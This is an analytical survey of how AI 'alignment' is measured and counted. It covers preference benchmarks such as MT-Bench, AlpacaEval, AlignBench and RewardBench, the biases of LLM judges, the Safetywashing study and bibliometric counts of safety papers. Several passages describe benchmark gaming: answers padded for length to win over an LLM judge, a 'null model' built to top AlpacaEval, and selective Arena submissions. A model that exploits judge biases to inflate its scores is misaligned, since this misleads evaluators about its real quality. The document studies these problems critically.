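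MT-Bench has held up less well, since a model that scores 8.99 out of 10 leaves little room for better models to score higher. Arena-Hard, a harder test from 2024, takes 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena and has GPT-4 compare each answer with a baseline model's. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) reports that Arena-Hard's creators found its results closer to the Arena votes than those of other common automatic tests. Researchers still use MT-Bench in small experiments, as Sinha's team did in June 2026, and *FairJudge* (2026) cites it as one of the foundations of using language models as judges.

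### AlpacaEval

In AlpacaEval, a benchmark from a group at Stanford, the tested model and a baseline model both answer a fixed list of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge model gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline, so GPT-4 Turbo scores exactly 50% against itself.

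The instructions for tatsu-lab's *AlpacaEval* recommend the benchmark as a quick and cheap proxy for human evaluation of simple tasks. They also warn that it does not measure the risks a model could pose and should not be used to decide whether to release one.

*YuLan* (2024), a report on an open language model, lists AlpacaEval under "Alignment Benchmarks" and takes a win rate above 55% as a sign of "superior alignment with human preferences". That win rate means only that a GPT-4 judge chose the model's answers over its rivals' a little more than half the time.

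### AlignBench

*AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023), which takes its name from alignment, is a benchmark for models that answer in Chinese. The team came mostly from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. The paper uses "alignment" both for a stage of training that includes supervised fine-tuning and RLHF and for the result of that training, which it calls a model's "Chinese alignment".

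AlignBench has 683 questions, which came from an online chat service and from researchers. GPT-4 drafted a reference answer to each question, and people corrected the drafts. To grade a model, GPT-4 compares the model's answer with the reference, writes an assessment and gives a mark from 1 to 10, with the reference counting as an 8. The criteria vary with the task, so creativity matters for a story and logic for a puzzle.

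The published overall score is the average of a reasoning score and a language score. This gives mathematics and logic half the weight, although they account for only 204 of the 683 questions. Zhipu's ChatGLM-turbo scored 7.49 for language, close to the 7.59 of GPT-4's June 2023 version, but only 5.00 for reasoning, against GPT-4's 7.47. Its lower overall alignment score, 6.24 against 7.53, was therefore due almost entirely to weaker mathematics and logic.

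AlignBench was still in use in April 2025, when *COIG-P* (2025) made it the main test of models' "alignment capabilities". The paper used GPT-4o as the judge and retested the other models, since scores from different judges are not comparable, and the 2023 scores are now out of date. Chinese developers also compete for votes on Arena, where Zhipu, now Z.ai, had a model in 28th place in November 2026.

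### RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models instead of chatbots. The researchers call reward models crucial to using RLHF "to align pretrained models to human preferences", and they wanted to know which values these models had learned. Each item is a prompt with two answers, and the researchers decided in advance which is better. The reward model gets the item right if it gives the better answer a higher score. Random guessing would get 50% of the items right.

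Four sections count equally towards the total: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A fifth section, of older preference data, counts half as much. ArmoRM, the highest-scoring open model in the 2024 paper, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the four main sections and 74.3 on the older data. Its total was therefore (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5, or 89.0.

Much of this has little to do with taste. In the reasoning section, for example, the better answer is often working code and the worse one has a bug. The older data, which includes the summaries from Stiennon's team, comes closest to recording what people simply liked, but Lambert and colleagues gave it less weight, partly because it is noisy.

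*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to *RewardBench*, takes most of its prompts from real users' conversations. Most of the test puts one good answer beside three bad ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original. Malik and colleagues tested accuracy rather than agreement with people's choices because they consider such choices subjective. They also found that the reward model with the highest score does not necessarily produce the best chatbot. In RLHF, performance can drop sharply if the reward model and the chatbot come from different model families.

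### Two ways to agree with people

Zheng and colleagues argued that GPT-4 could stand in for human judges because such models, often trained with RLHF, "already exhibit strong human alignment". This conflates writing answers that people like with picking the same winner as people when comparing answers written by others. A model can agree with people's choices and still write poor answers itself.

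To check GPT-4 as a judge, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, and they agreed with one another 81% of the time. These widely quoted figures leave out ties. With ties included, agreement on the first question of each pair was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people. Chance would give 33%. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two models were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was far better.

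A model used as a judge can rank other models well and still be unreliable about single answers. Liu and colleagues had people grade 3,200 answers from eight models on AlignBench. GPT-4's average marks for the eight models correlated with people's at 0.998, but its marks for individual answers correlated at only 0.638. When comparing pairs of answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 75% of the time.

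Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, tested how closely eight models matched human preferences when judging text and when writing it. They estimated how strongly features such as length, fluency and made-up facts influenced people's choices, then did the same for the models. The models weighed the features much as people did when judging, with a correlation of 0.822 for the best one, but the highest correlation for writing was only 0.289. To measure preferences in writing, the researchers asked each model for answers that would deserve each score from 1 to 5 and compared the answers. Because this is an odd request, the results may reflect what a model predicts graders will reward more than how it normally writes. In the summarizing task, the answers differed mostly in length, while people cared more about whether a summary kept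 the intent of the original.

### How a good judge can reward long answers

Suppose a model and a baseline both answer 100 questions, and people prefer each one's answer 50 times. A judge agrees with people on 80 of the pairs. As long as the two models write answers of similar length, the judge's 20 mistakes favor each model equally, and the model's win rate is 50%, which matches people's preferences.

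The developer now tells the model to write more, so its answer is always the longer one, but people like the new answers just as much as the old ones. The judge still agrees with people on 80 pairs, but it picks the longer answer in 16 of the other 20. The model gains 16 wins that people would have given to the baseline and loses 4 that people would have given to it, so its win rate becomes 50 + 16 − 4 = 62%. A paper could report this as a 12-point improvement in alignment with human preferences, although people's preferences haven't changed. Adding questions would not help, because most of the judge's mistakes favour the model.

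Language models used as judges can favour longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. AlpacaEval's designers had not corrected for length because people in their data also leaned towards longer answers. But once developers began to compete on the leaderboard, it became clear that they could exploit the judge's bias much further than they could have exploited people's.

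Dubois and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model of the judge. It predicts the probability $q$ that the judge will prefer the answer of model $m$ to that of the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$q = \sigma\left( \theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x \right)$$

The function $\sigma$ again turns any number into a probability. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the gap in general quality between the two models. $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function limits the effect of length, so each extra sentence matters less than the one before. $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi_m$ and $\psi_b$ are how much difficulty affects each model.

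After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the result over all 805 instructions. This estimates what the win rate would have been if the answers had been equally long. Suppose the quality and difficulty terms cancel out, $\phi$ is 0.65 and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then about 0.5 and $q$ is 0.62, the inflated figure from the example. Setting the length term to zero lowers $q$ to 0.50.

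The correction made the score much harder to manipulate. Before it, the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a win rate of 22.9% when prompted to be brief and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible. Afterwards the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, which measures how closely two rankings agree (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated, −1 if reversed), rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This rise is weaker evidence than the narrower range, because the paper's own test gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

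Open models with preference training fell the most in rank. A version of Mistral trained with KTO, whose answers were nearly twice as long as GPT-4's, dropped from 33.2% to 29.7%, while GPT-4 rose from 23.6% to 38.1%. Dubois and colleagues think open models may have been exploiting the length bias. If so, some of what papers reported as better alignment was only longer answers. Correcting for length can also penalize answers that are better because they cover more.

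Such a judge has other weaknesses besides length. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the highest length-controlled score in the benchmark's results file, 86.46%, belongs to a "null model" built to show how easily the test can be gamed. In August 2026, OpenTrain listed the benchmark's main code as last updated a year earlier.

### The "Safetywashing" study

Even an unbiased judge would not show why people prefer one model to another. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that much of the preference came from the models' general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety, and they tested dozens of safety benchmarks for this risk.

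They began by giving each model a single capability score, based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, including MMLU. They rescaled the results on each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The capability score of model $i$ is a weighted sum:

$$s_i = \sum_{j} B_{ij}\, v_j$$

$B_{ij}$ is the rescaled result of model $i$ on test $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight of that test. Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the models' scores out as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. With only two tests and equal weights, each weight would be 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.42. For the 26 chat models in the study, this single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in all 12 tests.

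Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the results on each safety benchmark. They did the same using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, in place of the capability scores. They reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
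|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 likes the answers | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors like the answers | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| CrowS-Pairs | The model shows less stereotyping | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | The model resists them | −0.31 | −0.15 |
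| WMDP, biosecurity part | The model lacks dangerous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 0.4 as low. They concluded that alignment evaluations "largely measure upstream model capabilities and compute investment". A company could therefore raise its alignment scores by training a bigger model and advertise the result as safety work, even if the bigger model was also more useful to someone planning a biological attack.

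About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were highly correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues say that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report this correlation, and that developers should not cite highly correlated benchmarks as evidence of safety. They add that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. Finally, they conclude much more broadly that alignment theory, the practice of reasoning from imagined future risks to present research problems, is "a counterproductive paradigm" for safety research.

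### Should a more capable assistant please people more?

Preference scores should correlate with ability. Someone who asks for help with a program wants it to run, so a model that programs better should win more votes. Ren and colleagues include among their own arguments against alignment research the point that people prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences is partly training for ability. Zheng and colleagues deliberately built this overlap into MT-Bench by including reasoning, mathematics and coding questions to separate models by core ability. The correlation is therefore not a defect in a test of how useful people find a chatbot, but it is a serious problem for anyone who offers the score as evidence of safety.

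The word "largely" fits MT-Bench better than Arena. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two rankings have in common, about 62% for MT-Bench and 39% for Arena. The correlations also don't prove that capability causes the higher scores, because companies that spend more on training may spend more on fine-tuning too.

Comparing finished models from different developers also hides how fine-tuning changes a single model. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. A preference score can evidently change a lot with little change in knowledge. Zheng and colleagues attributed the gain to the model learning a style that GPT-4 prefers, so the higher score does not show that the model became safer. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the base model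 constant is fairer, but they expect developers under competitive pressure to ignore such rules.

People who worry about advanced AI argue that alignment matters most when a system is capable but pursues the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did. Ren and colleagues respond that current alignment benchmarks fail to capture such cases. This is a good argument against using MT-Bench to measure alignment in the broad sense, and Christiano could easily accept it. But it does little to undermine alignment theory, which did not propose measuring success by votes on chatbot answers.

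Later evidence from Arena suggests that preference scores can also rise without any gain in ability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of how large companies used the site, found that Meta had privately tested at least 27 versions before it released Llama 4, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. The study estimated that a developer who enters ten nearly identical versions and publishes only the best can gain about 100 points. It also found that training a model on Arena data improved its results on Arena but made it do slightly worse on an outside benchmark. LMArena disputes the study, but Meta acknowledged that it had entered a version of Llama 4 optimized for the site, and the ordinary version ranked much lower.

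Among the best models, the ranking no longer follows the order of release either. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was in sixth place with 1503 points, while the later Opus 4.8 was 27th with 1482. The study by Ren and colleagues covered everything from a model with half a billion parameters to the strongest open models of early 2024, and voters can easily notice such large differences in ability. At the top of the 2026 ranking, the differences may be too small for most prompts to reveal, in which case style would have more influence on votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that voters' standards have also risen. In 2026 Arena also began to publish a separate factuality score, based on checking the claims in a model's answers instead of asking visitors which answer they liked.

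## Counts of the word and of the papers

Examples of "alignment" as a goal, a stage of training, a family of loss functions or a benchmark score are easy to find, but they do not show how common each use is. Several groups have counted search hits, keywords or whole papers. Depending on what they counted, the word has become rarer since 2019, or it belongs to a subject whose share of conference papers has grown 25-fold. None of them counted how often "alignment" is used in the narrow sense of preference fine-tuning.

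### The word across all of science

Mark Liberman posted the AAAI call for papers on Language Log, along with counts from Google's index of research. He searched for "alignment" in five-year periods since 1970, and for "results" to allow for growth in the index. The table below gives some of the periods, and its last column shows the ratio of the two counts.

| Years | Hits for "alignment" | Hits for "results" | "Alignment" per 100 "results" |
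|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1974 | 19,000 | 200,000 | 10 |
| 1990–1994 | 207,000 | 362,000 | 57 |
| 2005–2009 | 1,080,000 | 856,000 | 126 |
| 2010–2014 | 1,220,000 | 760,000 | 161 |
| 2015–2019 | 1,200,000 | 1,260,000 | 95 |
| 2020–2024 | 967,000 | 1,800,000 | 54 |

Between the last two periods, hits for "alignment" fell by about a fifth, while hits for "results" rose by 43%. The word seems to have become less popular even though "aligning language models" became a stock phrase in those years.

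An all-science count can easily miss a change like this, because machine learning is a small part of science, and a small decline in the larger fields would hide a large rise in machine learning. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives yearly totals for five leading AI conferences, which add up to 49,517 papers from 2020 to 2024. If all of them had contained "alignment", they would still make up only about 5% of the hits for the period. Preprints and smaller conferences would add to this, but most of the hits probably come from outside machine learning. Biologists align DNA sequences, engineers align lenses, and Liberman had recently advised an initiative called Aligning Research to Impact Autism.

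A more basic problem is that the table has more hits for "alignment" than for "results" from 2005 to 2014. It is hard to believe that more papers contained the rarer word. Google's totals are estimates, and these seem to be poor ones. Liberman called the search a "quick scan", and its numbers are too unreliable to show even whether "alignment" has become rarer in science as a whole.

### Keywords at the machine-learning conferences

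Counting only machine learning papers excludes the alignment of DNA and lenses but leaves some other senses of the word, since computer vision researchers also align images with one another. The ICLR conference is convenient to search because it publishes all its submissions, with keywords that the authors chose.

González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, collected 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024 and grouped the 200 most frequent keywords into 45 topics. There are topics for fairness, privacy, robustness, interpretability and large language models, but none for alignment, RLHF or human preferences. González-Márquez and Kobak left out very general keywords and any topic with fewer than 50 papers, so "alignment" was probably still an uncommon keyword. The last submissions came in only a few months after DPO appeared, too early to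 reflect most of the work that followed it.

Short lists of the most frequent keywords are available for later years. In Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview*, the top eight are five spellings of "large language model", two of "reinforcement learning", and "Diffusion Models", which has 161 uses. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* has the same mixture, with "Benchmark" in place of "Diffusion Models", and its eighth keyword has 329 uses. No spelling of "alignment" is in the 2026 top eight, so none can have had more than 329 uses. But the site counts "Reinforcement Learning" and "reinforcement learning" separately, and presumably does the same with "Alignment", "alignment" and "LLM alignment", so their combined total could be higher.

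ICLR also asks authors to choose a primary area for each submission. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, an anonymous forum post by root, reports that authors put 1,512 submissions for 2026, or 7.7%, in an area that combines alignment, fairness and safety. The post's total of 19,797 submissions is close to the 19,525 valid ones that ICLR reported, which is some reason to trust the post. But the area is a poor guide to the use of the word "alignment", because it includes fairness, and someone submitting a paper on a new preference loss could just as reasonably have chosen foundation models (3,962 submissions) or reinforcement learning (1,291).

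The growth of the conferences also inflates any raw count. Khanbayov and Kurban found 2,445 papers at their five conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, an eightfold increase. Work on language models grew even faster. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. If one in ten of these papers used the phrase "human preferences" in both 2023 and 2025, the number of papers with the phrase would have risen from 94 to 372, even though the share using it had not changed. A fair test would count the phrase per language-model paper each year.

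Khanbayov and Kurban also highlight ten fast-growing topics to watch from 2026. One is mechanistic interpretability, which had 13 papers in 2023 and 100 in 2025. Alignment is not on the list, but the list includes only topics that first reached three papers a year within the previous three years. An older term could therefore be growing quickly and still not appear.

### Phrases as a substitute for the word

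Another approach is to search for the names of methods, which are less ambiguous than "alignment" but go out of date quickly. *Paper Espresso* (2026), a study of trends in AI papers, found that RLHF accounted for about 25% of reinforcement learning papers in mid-2024. By early 2025, about 65% were about GRPO, an algorithm that developers often use with rewards a program can check. Someone who used "RLHF" to track alignment research would see its share fall sharply, mainly because researchers had started studying a different kind of training.

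Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, used a much longer list of phrases, and they arrived at a figure that seems to confirm the charge against the word. They searched Google Scholar for four kinds of alignment research on language models:

| Kind | Some of the search phrases |
|---|---|
| General alignment | RLHF, instruction tuning, direct preference optimization, reward modeling |
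| Structural alignment | Pareto optimal, constrained optimization, alignment tax |
| Legitimacy | pluralistic alignment, social choice, moral uncertainty |
| Interactional alignment | clarification questions, ambiguity resolution |

Each search also required "LLM" or "large language model". In 2022 the four kinds of alignment were fairly balanced, with structural alignment at 32.9%. By 2025 general alignment made up 82.9% of the publications that Bao and colleagues call alignment-related.

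The 83% is a share of the four kinds combined, not of all alignment research. The four kinds leave out interpretability, scalable oversight and most other work on more capable systems, so the total contains little alignment research in the broad sense. The general search matches any document that contains "instruction tuning" and "LLM", even if it never mentions "alignment" and only uses an instruction-tuned model as a tool. Some of the other searches are also loose. "LLM" is also the abbreviation of a law degree, so an article on social choice by someone with that degree could count towards legitimacy.

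The figure for 2025 also covers only publications Google had indexed by the end of January. Bao and colleagues wanted to show that researchers neglect conflicts between values, disagreement between people and ambiguous requests. Their searches do support the claim that work on these subjects is scarce compared with the literature that mentions RLHF or instruction tuning.

### Two classifications of conference papers

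A more careful approach is to read the papers, or at least to have a language model read their abstracts. In 2026 one team had DeepSeek V4 Flash read the abstracts of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted for their main conferences since 2019. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then sorted the safety papers into 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to each of these papers.

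Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the same three. They asked whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Because they had to identify which papers were about safety, they also produced a count of the field. In the table, 2026 covers only ICLR and ICML.

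| Year | Papers at three conferences | Safety papers | Share | Papers at ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 8,302 | – | – |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 8,633 | – | – |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
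| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – | – |

Silva and Oduro's totals leave 126 safety papers for 2021 and 2022 together, or 0.7%.

The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 to 999, a factor of 111. Most of this increase came from their share of accepted papers, which rose by a factor of 25, while the total number of accepted papers rose by a factor of 4.4. If the share had stayed at 0.3%, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026. Because the starting count was only nine, a few more or fewer papers that year would change the factor of 111 considerably. The share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled in both classifications.

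The two projects' close agreement is weaker evidence for their results than it seems. About 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers come from the same three conferences. Both projects used DeepSeek models that read only titles and abstracts, and their four classes have almost the same names. If these models tend to mistake one kind of paper for safety work, they probably did so in both projects.

Silva and Oduro checked their labels with a second model, Google's Gemma 4. On whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety or to drop it, the two models agreed 98% of the time. They were less consistent about the next step, which was to decide whether the concern was really one of the paper's aims. There they agreed 85% of the time, but most papers passed this step, so two models that labelled papers at random in the same proportions would often have agreed too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

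$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Silva and Oduro report a kappa of 0.46 for this step, so the models were only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. This kappa corresponds to a chance agreement of about 72%. One of the researchers then read the 34 papers in the sample on which the models disagreed, and sided with DeepSeek on 29. That is encouraging, but only one person did the check, and it left out the papers on which the models agreed.

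Both projects have a subject labelled "alignment training". It has 457 papers in the three-conference classification (20% of the safety papers and 0.8% of all accepted papers) and 398 in Silva and Oduro's (18% and 0.6%). Interpretability is larger in both, with 657 and 761 papers.

Silva and Oduro classify older theoretical alignment research, of the kind MIRI pursued, as "agent foundations". Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Researchers were still publishing this work at these conferences, with about six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, but the rest of the field had grown enormously.

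### Would a preference-optimization paper count?

A paper might begin its abstract by calling it crucial to align language models with human preferences, then propose a new version of DPO and report a higher win rate on AlpacaEval, without ever mentioning harm, misuse or advanced AI. Such a paper uses "alignment" only in the narrow sense, and these totals don't show whether it would count as safety research.

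Under Silva and Oduro's rules, the imagined paper should not count as a safety paper. According to the summary of their prompts that they have published so far, a paper belongs in the safety class only if safety is "at least a co-equal goal", and papers on performance with no safety, ethics or reliability focus go to general machine learning. The imagined paper might pass the first stage, because the definition of safety includes "aligning" highly capable systems and they instruct the model to choose safety or ethics when in doubt. But in the second stage the model scores how central the concern is, and papers that treat it as a side note are removed. This stage removed 990 of the 3,172 papers that the first had marked as safety. Silva and Oduro do not report how many of the 990 were about preference training.

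The paper would most likely fall under general capabilities in the three-conference classification, since the safety class is for work on "frontier & misalignment". The classification's makers acknowledge that the border between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. A model that reads only the abstract might mistake the word "align" for a sign of a safety motive the researchers never had.

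It is less certain whether the imagined paper would be counted in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). Roytburg and Miller, who published their complete prompt, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and first searched them for keywords. Their safety terms include "human feedback" and "AI alignment research", but not "alignment" alone, "human preferences" or "preference optimization". The imagined paper would therefore pass this search if its abstract spelled out "reinforcement learning from human feedback", but might fail if it said only "human preferences". It could also pass by accident, because the list contains general words such as "testing" and "validation". In a trial on unrelated papers, the safety keywords wrongly accepted 41%.

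Roytburg and Miller then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each remaining paper as mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. Their prompt defines safety as making sure advanced systems are "robust, reliable, and behave as intended", and lists value alignment as an example. It has no rule about the researchers' motives. A chatbot that gives answers people prefer is arguably behaving as intended, so the model could reasonably have classified a paper about one either way.

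Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for papers that appear in both datasets. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva and Oduro's method classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Many of the papers in the general class used safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. Agreement was much higher for ethics, at 81%.

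Other definitions are wider still. ETO's *how we define ai safety tools* counts research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions" with few side effects in real conditions. A paper on a camera that works in fog could qualify, as could much of the work on helpful chatbots.

The growth in safety papers therefore does not show that the narrow use of "alignment" grew. The stricter classifications exclude many of the papers in which that use is most common, so 457 and 398 are probably far too low as counts of papers on preference fine-tuning. The counts may also include some papers on other methods, because Silva and Oduro list alignment training under a heading that includes "unlearning" (training a model to forget something, such as dangerous knowledge). Bao and colleagues' searches overcount, because they include documents that mention preference training whatever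 their subject. As a result, preference training can seem to make up both a fraction of 1% of conference papers and most of the literature on alignment.

### Who writes the papers

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes the field as its members saw it just before ChatGPT, using 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 arXiv papers. The yearly total of these posts and papers grew from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Some of this growth reflects the forum's opening in 2018, which gave people a place to publish what they might otherwise have written elsewhere or not at all.

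Kirchner and colleagues used a program to sort the texts into five groups by similarity, then named the groups themselves. The largest, "alignment foundations", had 988 items and covered the theoretical work from which the field had grown. Language models came under "tool alignment", which had 593 items. The other three groups were agent alignment, value alignment and AI governance. This 2022 survey, by people close to the field, therefore treated work on language models as one of five parts of alignment research. Kirchner and colleagues say the number five was partly a matter of judgement, but no reasonable choice would have made language models the whole subject.

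Their method was also likely to find the kind of work they already knew. They noticed that their collection of preprints dropped off sharply after 2019 and suspected that they had missed recent papers. So they trained a classifier to distinguish known alignment papers from other papers cited in them, and ran it on the AI section of arXiv. It found enough new papers to remove the drop. But the classifier had learned to recognize alignment research from a list that members of the field had compiled, and they did not run it on arXiv's separate section for language research. It could easily have missed a paper on preference training by people with no connection to the forum.

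Since 2019, most of the growth at conferences has come from outside the established safety organisations. The three-conference project compared the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper with a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including the safety work of the large AI companies. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a known connection to an entry on the list. In 2026, 150 papers had one, out of the 954 whose text the team could retrieve. The number of papers without a known connection rose from 4 to 804.

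The team estimates that it missed about 10% of the connections. Counting those would raise the 2026 figure only from 16% to about 17%. The list is a bigger source of uncertainty, because a university group that has worked on safety for years would count as an outsider if nobody had added it. Even so, most of the people now writing safety papers clearly do not belong to the organisations that first gave "alignment" its meaning in AI. They may have learned the word from surveys, papers on RLHF or the older literature, and the project did not record which sense they use.

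Roytburg and Miller looked at a different division, between safety researchers and ethics researchers. Both groups talk about making AI agree with human values. In Roytburg and Miller's account, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values a system serves. After filtering, 6,442 papers remained, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

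Roytburg and Miller then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the set. They report that 83.1% of all collaborations were within one group, compared with 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the groups counts once in the total but against each group separately. A chain of at most five co-author links connected a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

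The divide is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their own papers. When two people write a safety paper together, that paper moves both towards the safety label, and their collaboration then counts as evidence that safety researchers tend to work with each other. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it breaks the link between the papers and the labels. About half of the authors also used both safety and ethics keywords. The three percentages are consistent only if the calculation excludes these people or assigns each of them to one side, and either choice hides some of the overlap.

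The smaller gap in reachability may be more informative about the word's history than the 83%. People in the two groups are somewhat further apart than expected by chance, but they publish at many of the same conferences. Silva and Oduro found that 66% of ethics papers appeared at the mainstream machine-learning and language conferences, where a researcher can encounter "alignment" both as a question of justice and as a loss function.

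### Could AI-assisted writing have raised the count?

Researchers increasingly use chatbots to write or edit their papers, and ICLR listed the rise of language models in submissions and reviews among the challenges of its 2026 conference. Chatbots overuse certain words. If "align" is one of them, it could become more common without any change in what people study, so this possibility is worth checking.

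Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, tested for overuse directly. They took 42,000 medical abstracts from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and cut each one in half. They gave the first half to twelve models, a base model and a chat version from each of six families, and compared the continuations with the half that people had written. To keep long texts from having an advantage, they looked at a stretch of 50 tokens in each and recorded whether a word occurred there at all. Their estimate of how common a word $w$ is in a set of texts $S$ is

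$$\ell_S(w) = \frac{c_S(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}}{R + 1}$$

where $c_S(w)$ is the number of stretches that contain the word and $R$ is the number of texts. The added half keeps the estimate above zero for words that never occur.

Suppose there are 40,000 texts, and a word occurs in 200 of the passages written by humans, 240 of those from a base model and 800 of those from its chat version. The estimated rates are 0.5%, 0.6% and 2.0%. The chat model overuses the word, and almost all of the overuse appeared after the base model was made. Juzek and colleagues attribute such increases to preference training. Their comparison only partly supports this, because the chat models had also been through instruction tuning, which could have changed their vocabulary too.

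They single out "suggest", "additionally" and "strategy" as overused, and cite "delve", "intricate" and "furthermore" as examples from earlier research. "Align" is not among these words, but they are only examples, and a word could be overused without being striking enough to mention. The test also used medical abstracts, so it provides little evidence about how chatbots write about machine learning.

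The form of the word would help distinguish the two explanations. A chatbot's writing habits would be more likely to produce phrases that fit any subject, such as "this aligns with previous findings", than the name of a topic, such as "language model alignment", which they would be much less likely to produce. They would also make the verb more common in medicine and economics as well as in AI. Liberman's table gives no sign of a general rise, but it counts only the noun, and only two of its last five years came after ChatGPT's release.

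Juzek and colleagues give "alignment" another meaning. They use "lexical alignment" for the match between a model's word choices and people's, and they treat the overuse of "delve" as a form of misalignment. They identify the training that other researchers call alignment as a likely cause. A search for "alignment" would count their paper alongside one on a new version of DPO.

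## What papers that claim alignment say they align models to

Several teams have read papers, or at least their abstracts, and recorded what each one aligns a model to. None found a single narrow meaning of "alignment". In the most detailed recent study, the largest group of abstracts did not make the target clear, and about a quarter of the papers treated alignment as gathering and optimizing preferences. But each team's search terms favoured some senses of the word over others, and no team set out to test whether the word's meaning had narrowed.

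### From 37,260 papers to 281

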